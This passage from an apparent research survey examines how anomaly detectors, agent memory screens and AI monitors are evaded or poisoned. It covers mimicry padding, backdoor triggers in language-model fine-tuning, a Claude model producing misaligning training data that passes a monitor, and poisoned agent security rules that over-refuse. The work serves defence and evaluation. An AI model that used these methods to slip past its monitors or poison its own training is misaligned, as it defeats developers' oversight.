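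Running several detectors at once did not help much. Goyal and colleagues combined StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector on the DARPA data. When they added padding in normal proportions first and the rare paths second, the rare paths disturbed the proportions, and StreamSpot and Unicorn raised alarms. When they reversed the order, the padding covered up the rare paths, and the attack evaded all three detectors.

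An attacker who guessed the detectors' settings wrong did nearly as well. Goyal and colleagues changed one important setting in each of these detectors without redesigning the padding. Evasion stayed at 100% in every case but one, where it fell to 86%. However, a few of the changed detectors could barely detect even the original attack.

They also ran the attack on a live virtual machine, because an attacker may not be able to reproduce changes made by editing a graph file. The detectors had been trained on Firefox visiting YouTube and CNN. After breaking in, the attacker ran a short script that visited ordinary websites, then stole the data. With access to the logs, the attacker evaded all three detectors. Without access, the attacker had to guess which sites the victim might visit but still set off no alarms, though some of the visits appeared among ProvDetector's 20 rarest paths.

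### Making the attack's own steps look ordinary

In these experiments the suspicious steps were still in the graph, surrounded by harmless ones. A detector that scores each node or edge separately might find them, because padding elsewhere barely changes the score of a single malicious process. Goyal and colleagues suggested this as a defence, and much of the later work adopted it.

An attack published the same year had already begun to undermine it. *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) describes ProvNinja, a system that finds the steps in an attack that are rarest on ordinary machines and replaces each with a longer chain of common steps that leads to the same result. For instance, if one program hardly ever starts another directly, the attacker can go through intermediate programs that often start each other.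 ProvNinja then turns the revised plan into real actions on a system.

Across two realistic intrusions and a large collection of malware that runs without leaving files on disk, ProvNinja reduced detection rates by up to 59%. That is well short of Goyal's 100%, so detectors still caught many of the rewritten attacks. But unlike padding, ProvNinja changes the evidence that a node-by-node detector depends on, so a detector that withstands Goyal's attack may still be weak against this one.

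### The defenders' reply

A detector can also look robust only because it was tested with a weak attack. Goyal and colleagues tried RL-S2V, a general tool that learns by trial and error how to change a graph so that a classifier mislabels it. They ran it against StreamSpot, the simplest of their targets, for seven days in each of several configurations, and it never succeeded. Their own method produced a successful attack in under two seconds.

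Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built MirGuard, the earliest of three recent detectors presented as robust, specifically to resist manipulated graphs. During training, it receives altered copies of each graph, with nodes and edges added or removed and features swapped between nodes of the same type. The alterations follow simple rules, such as never linking a file directly to a network connection. MirGuard learns to give all copies of a graph similar encodings, so small changes to the graph should matter less.

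Sang and colleagues tested MirGuard with five kinds of manipulation at rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. Three changed the graphs under inspection by altering the features of malicious nodes, linking them to harmless ones, or both. The other two corrupted the training data. Performance was measured by F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Under the heaviest linking attack, MirGuard's score fell from 0.989 to 0.887, while the scores of three other detectors fell to between 0.489 and 0.657.

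MirGuard is a real improvement over its competitors, but the attacks used to test it were generic. Sang and colleagues based them on earlier evasion research without running Goyal's code, and did not design an attack against MirGuard. The tests also closely resemble the training, since both add edges and swap features. An attacker who knew how MirGuard worked would look for changes that the training left out. Sang and colleagues argue that large manipulations are hard to carry out unnoticed in practice. That may be true on a closely watched server, but in Goyal's live experiment a script that opened web pages was enough.

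*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) groups processes by program name, files by file name and connections by port number, and learns how each group normally behaves. If a process has the name of the web server nginx but behaves like a file-search tool, ProvAgent raises an alarm. A team of language-model agents, running on DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2, then investigates the alarms.

Yan and colleagues ran Goyal's published code on one DARPA dataset and report that detection remained stable. They explain that padding tends to make a process behave unlike others of the same name, which makes it more suspicious. This is a sensible explanation for why Goyal's padding failed, as that code was written to fool detectors that summarise a whole graph. It does not cover an attacker who chooses padding to suit the program they have taken over. Programs with different names can also behave almost identically.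 Most of ProvAgent's false alarms come from such pairs, such as the commands mv, which moves files, and sleep, which waits. An attacker could probably exploit this overlap, but Yan and colleagues did not design an attack that tried to.

*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) presents ProvFusion, which gives every node three scores: how unusual its name or path is, how unusual its connections are, and how implausible its interactions are. Seven rules combine these scores, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of them mark it as anomalous. On six DARPA datasets, it found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes with 6.2 false alarms, while the next-best system found 7.2 with 136.5 false alarms.

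Yang and colleagues also reproduced Goyal's attack. They write that ProvFusion still identified every malicious node, but the counts in their appendix don't quite agree:

| Edges added | Malicious nodes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 |

Losing two of 24 detections is a small decline, but Goyal and colleagues needed between 10,000 and 80,000 added edges on DARPA data, and this test stopped at half the lower figure. The rise in false alarms also matters, because an analyst has to investigate each one, and an attacker may be content to hide the real alarms among them.

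Yang and colleagues say that Goyal's attack isn't well suited to testing detectors that score nodes and edges, and that the next step is to design an attack that is. They report that an earlier benchmark also found such detectors largely unaffected by Goyal's attack. These results are decent evidence that scoring individual nodes and edges defeats whole-graph padding. They don't show how the same detectors would do against an attacker who was trying to evade them, whether with ProvNinja's substitutions or something new.

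### Thirty-five broken defences in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have had the same argument, and theirs is longer and better documented. It began with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. A photograph of a cat with small changes to its pixels may still look like a cat to a person, but the model may classify it as a lorry. Several groups proposed detecting such inputs by their statistical differences from natural ones.

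Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Wagner had also co-written the 2002 paper on mimicry attacks, and the approach is recognisably similar. Instead of attacking the classifier and hoping that the detector wouldn't notice, they searched for an input that would fool both. In simplified form, the attacker starts with an image $x$ and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

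$$\|\delta\| + c\,\bigl[L_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta) + L_{\text{detector}}(x+\delta)\bigr].$$

The first term keeps the change small. $L_{\text{classifier}}$ is low when the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{detector}}$ is low when the detector accepts the image. The constant $c$ weighs these two goals against the size of the change. This method uses calculus to do the same search Wagner and Soto did for a trace that was both harmful and acceptable.

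All ten detectors failed, though a few forced the attacker to make larger changes. The most notable of these ran the classifier repeatedly with some of its connections switched off at random and measured how much the answers varied. Like Gao's use of return addresses, it made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

After that, researchers increasingly tested new defences against adaptive attackers, but these tests were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, although most had come with adaptive tests. In the original tests, researchers had often adapted an existing attack without aiming it at the component the defence relied on, or had made the attack so complicated that it failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. No single method broke every defence,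 so running a standard set of attacks can't replace analysing each defence individually.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) applied the same approach to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads. Some of these defences were filters that screen text before the model acts on it. The attacks used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The success rates originally reported for most of these defences were close to zero.

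The defences in these three papers were chosen because they seemed worth attacking, so the 35 out of 35 result doesn't come from a random sample. It still shows that a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works when the attacks predate the defence.

A claim of robustness should therefore be tested by someone who knows how the detector works, including its features and threshold, and who ideally didn't build it. The tester has to design an attack against that detector and keep revising the attack when it fails. The attack must still achieve the attacker's goal, on a real system where possible, with a budget at least as large as the one that beat earlier detectors. The detector's settings have to stay fixed throughout, and the results should include both the detection rate and the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything can't be evaded.

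One successful attack refutes the claim, but how much a failed attack supports it depends on how hard the attacker tried. Many real attackers will know less than this test assumes, and a defence that stops them is still useful. The claim for such a defence should then be limited to attackers with limited knowledge, and its evaluation should test how much knowledge an attacker needs to get past it. Goyal's attacker got past three detectors by guessing which websites the victim might visit.

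An adaptive test of ProvFusion would involve rewriting an attack until none of its nodes received more than three of the seven votes. This may be feasible, since ProvFusion missed one of the 14 intrusions in the DARPA exercises it was tested on, a malicious Android app that wasn't designed to evade it. One of the app's nodes had ordinary attributes and interactions, and only its connections looked unusual. Another looked unusual on all three scores, but its combined score fell just below the threshold.

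## What happens when the attacker can shape the data a filter or model learns from?

In most of these experiments, the detector had finished learning what was normal before the attacker arrived. A detector in daily use often has to keep learning, because the system it monitors changes. When a company installs new software or a website gains visitors, for example, last month's model of normal behaviour starts to raise false alarms. Operators usually retrain the detector on recent data, but some of that data may come from the attacker.

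### Dragging the centre

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on an anomaly detector for backbone networks, which carry internet traffic over long distances, and developed a defence against them. The detector finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic and treats whatever they leave unexplained as anomalous. An attacker who adds fluctuating traffic along the route of a planned attack may turn that fluctuation into one of the main patterns, so that the detector treats the attack itself as normal.

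In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast an attacker can shift a simpler detector. The detector averages its stored data points to get a centre, and flags any new point more than a fixed radius away. Accepted points enter the average. The attacker can add points but can't edit or delete existing ones, and wants the detector to accept a target point that is currently too far out. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves slightly towards the target, and the edge moves with it.

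Suppose a detector screens requests to a web server by size alone. It accepts any request within 10 KB of a centre, which is an average over 100 requests and starts at 50 KB. An attacker wants to send a 75 KB exploit. The attacker first sends a 60 KB request, which moves the centre by a hundredth of the 10 KB gap, to 50.1 KB. The detector now accepts requests up to 60.1 KB, so the attacker makes the second request that size. After 150 such requests, the centre is at 65 KB and the detector accepts the exploit.

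This detector has a fixed window of $n$ points and drops one of average size whenever it adds a new one. After $i$ poisoned points, the centre has moved by

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

radii. A detector that never drops anything is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before:

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right).$$

In the example, the attacker would need about 350 requests instead of 150. A 95 KB exploit would take about 3,200 instead of 350, because the number of requests now grows exponentially with the distance. But a detector that keeps all its data also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes, and it was being retrained so that it could adapt.

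Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied, but the centre still moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points. When the detector measured many features, the centre moved about as fast as under the simple rule.

### How honest data limits the drift

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. In practice, honest requests pull the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the data, and suppose that honest requests still average 50 KB. When the centre has moved $D$ radii, each poisoned request pushes it a further $1/n$ and each honest one pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The drift stops when the two balance:

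$$\nu = (1-\nu)\,D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

| Attacker's share of requests | Furthest the centre moves, on average | Largest request then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.5 KB | 60.5 KB |
| 20% | 52.5 KB | 62.5 KB |
| 50% | 60 KB | 70 KB |
| 60% | 65 KB | 75 KB |

An attacker with 5% of the traffic could keep attacking for years without getting the 75 KB exploit accepted. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, but it assumes that the detector keeps learning from honest requests wherever the centre is. Once the centre reaches 60 KB, the detector rejects honest requests below 50 KB, so those requests no longer pull the centre back.

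In a longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), Kloft and Laskov removed this assumption and added a safeguard. If the false positive rate rises above a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and pauses its learning. The bound becomes

$$D \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

If the attacker has a 5% share and false positives are limited to 1%, the centre moves on average to at most 50.6 KB, which is hardly worse than before. But the operator has to be able to tell which alarms are false, and the proof also assumes that honest traffic does not shift. If customers began sending larger requests, the safeguard would treat the change as an attack.

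Real exploits were much closer to normal than the one in the example. Kloft and Laskov took 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of exploit, and compared them by the three-byte sequences they contained. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. An attacker therefore needed to control 5% to 15% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. The formula also agreed with a simulation of one exploit. It gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and the simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

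An attacker would have to generate a lot of traffic to make up 15% of a busy website's total. A screen for agent memory may learn from far less data. Gowda calibrated MEMSAD on 50 entries, and 5% of 50 is two or three. MEMSAD is a different kind of detector, so poisoning it may take a different share, but the smaller the calibration set, the fewer entries an attacker needs to reach any given share. Defenders can also estimate how many poisoned samples an attacker would need against other detectors. The thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* derives the expected minimum for three common kinds.

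### Removing outliers before training

Some systems learn from a fixed collection of data instead of a stream. As *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out, an attacker usually can't access the training database directly but may be able to add data to it. Developers of malware detectors, for instance, gather samples from public repositories and from honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attacks. An obvious precaution is to remove outliers before training. The reasoning is that poison has to differ from clean data to do any harm, so removing the data that differs most should remove the poison.

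*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this reasoning on simple classifiers, such as one that separates spam from legitimate email. It used five filters, each removing the most anomalous 5% of the examples in each class. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data.

| The filter removes examples that are | How the attacker gets past it |
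|---|---|
| far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Place the poisoned examples close together |
| badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | Place them close together, so that the model gains more by fitting them |
| unexplained by the main patterns of variation | Place them close together, so that they help to form a pattern |
| far from the average of their class | Search only within the allowed distance |
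| far from that average along the line joining the two classes | Search only within the allowed distance |

Let $D_c$ be the clean data, $D_p$ the poisoned examples, $\epsilon$ the poisoned fraction and $F$ the set of examples that the filters accept. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(\hat\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |D_p| = \epsilon\,|D_c| \;\text{ and }\; D_p \subseteq F,$$

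where $\hat\theta$ is the model that results from training on $D_c$ and $D_p$ together, and $L$ measures its errors on new data. This resembles Wagner and Soto's search for a trace that is both harmful and acceptable. The difference is that the harm lies in the trained model, so the attacker has to predict what training will do.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for the classifiers they used and with the set of accepted examples held fixed, an attacker who can produce a model with many different poisoned examples can produce the same model with only two, one in each class, repeated as often as necessary. This makes the search for poisoned examples much easier. Repetition also helps the attacker because a tight cluster gets past three of the filters. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to make the copies differ.

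On Enron emails, the attacks raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, they raised it from 12% to 29%. The Enron training set contained 4,137 emails, so the attacker added about 124. Each filter removed more than 200, enough to have included all the poisoned ones.

The filters did stop all the earlier attacks that took no account of them. Even the new attacks had almost no effect on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. A previous study had proved that the two filters based on class averages, used together, limit the damage any attack of this size can do on that dataset. The digits are easy to tell apart, and the dataset has 13,007 images with 784 features each, whereas the email dataset has more features than emails. Text stored by an agent is probably more like the emails, with many features and few examples.

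The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker also didn't have to write emails that made sense, because the classifier read each one as a list of word counts. This second advantage matters more for agents. A person might have spotted a poisoned email at once, and a language-model auditor would probably flag it too. An attacker who has to write plausible text has fewer options, and these results don't show how many are left.

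### Poison with the right label

Koh's attacker also chose the labels, starting from mislabeled examples. A reviewer who read the emails might notice obvious spam marked as legitimate. Clean-label poisoning removes this clue, because every poisoned example has the label a careful reviewer would give it.

A correctly labelled example can still do harm by teaching the model to rely on the wrong feature. Suppose an attacker adds a small mark to some photographs of dogs and labels them "dog". If the model learns that the mark means "dog", the attacker can later add the mark to a photograph of a cat to make the model label it "dog". The mark is the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present.

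The photographs already look like dogs, so the model can ignore the attacker's mark. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that solved this problem by making the natural features harder to use, so that the mark became easier to learn than those features. A trajectory that records a genuine success but misleads an agent raises the same problem for a reviewer, who can check the outcome and find nothing wrong.

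### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data of the right kind can also make a model rely on a trigger, and in their experiments it made the poison stronger. Defenders commonly describe a poisoning attack by the share of the data it needs, but this assumes that more clean data makes the poison weaker or at least no stronger.

In the simplest case, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They trained a small network on these images together with ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they later put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised the figure to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from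 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the rise.

Their explanation is that the poisoned images alone are ambiguous. In the original training data, every image of a 0 to 4 has both a patch and the label "7", so the network can predict the label from the digit's shape and largely ignore the patch. The clean images have the same shapes with different labels, so the network has to use the patch to predict "7", and it then does the same when the patch appears on other digits.

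Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned two small language models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the output of a model instructed to answer in German, although the output contained no German. Qwen3-8B never answered in German afterwards. When they added a large amount of clean data of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

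Another experiment measured misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend. After training on poisoned data alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 4.3% before training. With clean data added, the figure was 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at about 4%. These percentages come from the worst point in each training run, so they may overstate the rate in a finished model.

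The evidence comes from small models and from poison that the researchers built themselves. The clean data also has to resemble the poison. General instruction data had a weaker effect on misalignment and none in the German experiment. Even so, the results undermine a natural way to check a suspicious batch of data, which is to train a model on that batch alone, because the batch may do nothing until the defender mixes it with the rest of the training data.

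An agent that trains on its own trajectories may supply the contrasting data itself, because its trajectories share a format and record similar work. ENGRAM, for example, trains Qwen3-8B this way. Suppose an attacker adds a few trajectories to the coding agent's training data in which the agent skips the tests for updates to copied library code. The agent runs the tests in all its other trajectories, which could help the model learn to skip them only for that type of change.

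Clarke and colleagues did not test agent trajectories. A skipped test is easier to detect because it shows up in the agent's trace, whereas their data contained no German for a filter to find. They suggest removing anything that identifies a dataset's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing the dataset with other data, but have not tested this. Removing such markers would not help in the coding example, where the task itself is the trigger.

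### Data written to pass a monitor

Developers also use monitors that check training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could get past a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. They asked a Claude model to produce training data that the monitor would accept but that would make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

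Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the attacker. An outsider who plants text for an agent to read may never learn whether a screen rejected it, so they have little chance to improve. The monitor is also only one of several defences at Anthropic. The experiment therefore shows that such data exists and that a determined search can find it, but not how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

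Wagner and Soto's program could search only among variants of an attack that somebody had already written down. A language model can propose new variants itself, so mounting an adaptive attack depends more on computing power and less on an expert's time. Developers can use the same automated search to find weaknesses in their monitors before attackers do, which was the purpose of the experiment.

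The result means that when an agent trains on its own trajectories, a trajectory can pass a content screen and still be unsafe to learn from. The developer therefore also has to test the trained agent, but if Clarke and colleagues' results carry over, those tests could miss a learned behaviour unless they happen to include its trigger.

### A caught attack that teaches the wrong rule

Some defences learn from the attacks they catch, and an attacker can exploit this even when the defence recognises the attack. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied Self-Evolving Defense (SED). After each task, a language model judges whether the agent's trajectory was harmful. If it was, SED writes a general security rule and stores it for later tasks.

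The attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeys, and SED correctly classifies the trajectory as harmful. The correct rule would bar the agent from changing a channel's membership on instructions from untrusted text, but SED sometimes writes a rule that treats any membership change as unsafe. In one set of ten runs, 10 of the 25 rules it proposed were too broad.

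Noor and Jiang used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday tasks with attacks planted in the material the agents read. The agent ran on a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the trajectories and wrote the rules. Without the poisoned episode, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, but after a single poisoned episode it completed only 18.

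An operator could easily miss the problem, because tests of security and general ability would both have given perfect scores. The defence blocked the original attack in all 60 attempts, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the success rate was 36% in the first batch of runs and 52% in the second, and all the requests fell into five closely related types. Still, every poisoned run in both batches failed at least one legitimate request. Later harmless work raised the success rate to between 60% and 65%, although the rule stayed in memory.

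Noor and Jiang cite a similar pattern in another defence, Membrane. When 20% of Membrane's memory was poisoned, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%.

The attack on SED works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Agents running on GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored it every time, so SED had no harmful trajectory to learn from. SED can also learn a bad rule without an attacker, because its judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

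Designers of automatic signature learning faced a similar problem in the 2000s. Their systems collected samples of an attack, such as a computer worm, looked for strings of bytes that the samples shared, and blocked traffic containing those strings. But the attacker decides what the samples have in common. If the attacker includes a string that is common in ordinary traffic, the system may learn to block legitimate users. Newsome, Karp and Song, whose 2006 paper Kloft and Laskov cite, showed that an attacker can obstruct signature learning even when every sample is correctly labelled, so checking that each sample really is an attack does not help.

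Unlike the worm's author, who had to add misleading strings, Noor and Jiang's attacker added nothing to an ordinary attack. A single harmful example does not show where the rule should stop, so Noor and Jiang also gave SED a similar but legitimate request, which raised the agent's success rate from 52% to 82%. Contrast helps the defender here, as it helped the attacker in Clarke's experiments, because two examples that differ in one respect show the learner which feature matters. In this case, the feature is whether the request came from the user or from untrusted text.

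They also built an automatic check that tests each new rule on invented legitimate requests and narrows the rule if it would block them. The check raised the success rate to 88%. When the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, the order was reversed. The matched example raised success from 44% to 72%, while the check raised it to 60%. Neither method restored full performance. Some refusals remained even when the rule was worded correctly, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

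Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, such as burying a useful rule under many others or hiding the attacker's instructions in a stored rule, but all five failed. In one, they planted fake logs and receipts as evidence that a harmful action had taken place. These did not mislead the judge in any of ten cases, because it evaluated what the agent had actually done.

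## What carries over from intrusion detection to agent experience, and what does not?

Intrusion detectors examine system calls, while a screen for agent experience mostly examines sentences, so attackers may need quite different methods. The same limit on separating malicious items from harmless ones applies to both, because it depends only on how much the two kinds of item overlap in the features being measured.

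### The most that any screen can catch

Let $P$ be the distribution of those features among harmless items and $Q$ their distribution among poisoned ones. The total variation distance between the two is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{B}\,|Q(B)-P(B)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |q(x)-p(x)|,$$

where $B$ is any set of feature values, and $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the shares of harmless and poisoned items with the value $x$. The distance is 0 if harmless and poisoned items have the same mix of values, and 1 if they never share a value.

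A screen flags items whose features fall in some set $B$. Its detection rate is then $Q(B)$ and its false positive rate is $P(B)$, so

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Researchers have mostly used this inequality to study detectors of AI-written text, as in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026). It applies equally to memory entries. If the distance is 0.10, a screen with a 1% false positive rate catches at most 11% of the poisoned entries.

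Suppose a simple screen sorts a coding agent's notes into three kinds, with these invented shares:

| Kind of note | Harmless notes | Poisoned notes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine wording | 90% | 80% |
| Refers to another project | 8% | 15% |
| Contains a command | 2% | 5% |

The distance is half the sum of 10, 7 and 3 percentage points, or 0.10. If the screen flags every note that isn't routine, it catches 20% of the poison and 10% of the harmless notes, a gap equal to the full distance. If the defender can tolerate only 1% false positives, the best option is to flag a random half of the notes with commands, which catches 2.5% of the poison. The 11% is an upper limit, and a real screen may catch far less.

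The limit also assumes that the defender knows what poisoned items look like. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves that the smallest possible sum of the rates of missed poison and false positives is $1-\mathrm{TV}$. A screen reaches this minimum by flagging every value that is more common among poisoned items than among harmless ones. In the example, the sum is 80% plus 10%. Flagging values this way requires knowing how common each one is among poisoned items, but an anomaly screen has learned only what harmless items look like. The screen will therefore do badly when the distance is small, and may still do badly when it is large.

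Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, as *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, but a better detector may use information that a cruder detector discards. For the planted note about upstream tests, the distance may be close to zero if the screen sees only the text, and close to one if it also sees the build server's logs. The attacker can also change the distance by choosing what to write, and in-distribution poisoning succeeds completely when the attacker reduces the distance to zero.

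### Judging related items together

A defender can do better by judging several items from the same source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the example of a Twitter account that may belong to a bot. One post is weak evidence, but a hundred posts may be enough to tell whether it does. If the items are independent, the distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially as the number of items grows.

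In the invented example, the screen flags 10% of harmless notes and 20% of poisoned ones. The defender could count the flagged notes from each source and reject the source if there are too many. Assuming independent notes, the binomial distribution gives these rates:

| Notes per source | Reject the source at | Harmless sources rejected | Poisoned sources rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 flagged notes | 0.9% | 6% |
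| 50 | 11 flagged notes | 0.9% | 42% |
| 100 | 18 flagged notes | 1.0% | 73% |

This would help against someone who contributes many poisoned trajectories under one name, but it would do little against an attacker who needs only one successful write or who spreads a few entries over several accounts. The entries also need to be independent, since five paraphrases of a note provide hardly more evidence than one. The attacker can also mix in harmless items. The MemoryGraft attack planted 10 unsafe records among 100 sound ones. At the rates in the example, a screen would flag about 10.9% of such a collection, compared with 10% of an entirely harmless one.

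### When most alarms are false

Even a screen that detects most poison can be hard to use if poison is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for intrusion detectors using Bayes' theorem. If a share $\pi$ of items is poisoned, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

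Suppose 10 of 10,000 memory entries are poisoned, and a screen has a 75% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. On average, it flags 7.5 poisoned entries and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 7 in 100 alarms are real. Detecting every poisoned entry would raise this to just 9 in 100. To make half the alarms real without changing the detection rate, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.075%.

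Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logged a million records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. He had found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a device long before false alarms become that common.

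Tests of agent monitors usually hide how many false alarms a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also tested their own detectors on tool traces. One detector scored a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one.

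The share of alarms that are real depends about as much on the kind of harmless work as on the number of attacks. That detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those in the benchmark's set of hard cases. At the same 2% attack rate, 12% of alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 4% if all of them were hard. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless items it was measured on.

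Language-model monitors had the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for judging whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 10% of its alarms on the AgentDojo benchmark would be real when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and 32% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On another benchmark, AgentDrift, the figure for Claude fell to about 5%.

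Axelsson's argument is weaker when nobody has to read the alarms. A memory system can reject a doubtful entry, and the agent may manage without it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested memory defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the model for the agent and for the two defences that needed a language model. An anomaly screen blocked 0.4% of the conversation turns. A filter at retrieval dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged and withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions. In an audit of 50 of those drops, only two had any justification in the memory's content.

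Neither defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. Conversations often repeat the same facts, so losing one memory may not matter. A coding agent, however, may have only one note about an unusual build step, and rejecting it would do more harm. Bhowmik also cites an earlier result from a different setting, AgentDojo, where a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

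### Padding, unread meaning and the normal corpus

The parts of a mimicry attack have fairly clear counterparts in agent experience, but they don't work in quite the same way.

| Intrusion detection | Agent experience | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| No-ops that pad the attack | Paraphrase and padding | New wording may change how the agent responds |
| Arguments the detector ignores | Meaning the screen does not read | The text may not reveal whether a claim is true |
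| The database of normal runs | The corpus of stored experience | Most harmless entries are new |

Padding can lower a detector's score. In AgentDrift, hijacked sessions tended to contain shorter tool results, and Abbasi and colleagues' detectors learned to rely on this. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked session, the detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the detector described above, from 68% to zero for one that used the sequence of tools, and from 80% to 53% for one that used embeddings of each step.

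On AgentDojo, the length of tool results was a weak signal in the opposite direction, and the same padding slightly improved detection. An attacker therefore has to know what the detector has learned. Abbasi and colleagues also didn't test whether the padded attacks still worked. Wagner and Soto could insert many failed system calls because those calls reliably do nothing, but extra sentences may distract the agent from the attacker's instructions or make it suspicious.

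Detectors that ignore arguments have the same problem with tool traces as with system-call logs. If an agent looks up a contact in its memory and then sends an email, a detector that sees only the tool names can't tell whether the address belongs to a colleague or an attacker. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, a detector based on this sequence of calls flagged 25% to 58% of harmless sessions across 13 models. With one attack per hundred sessions, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real.

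Reading the arguments did not solve the problem. When the detector also checked the recipient and treated outside addresses as suspicious, it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the organisation. The address did not show whether the user wanted to write to that person.

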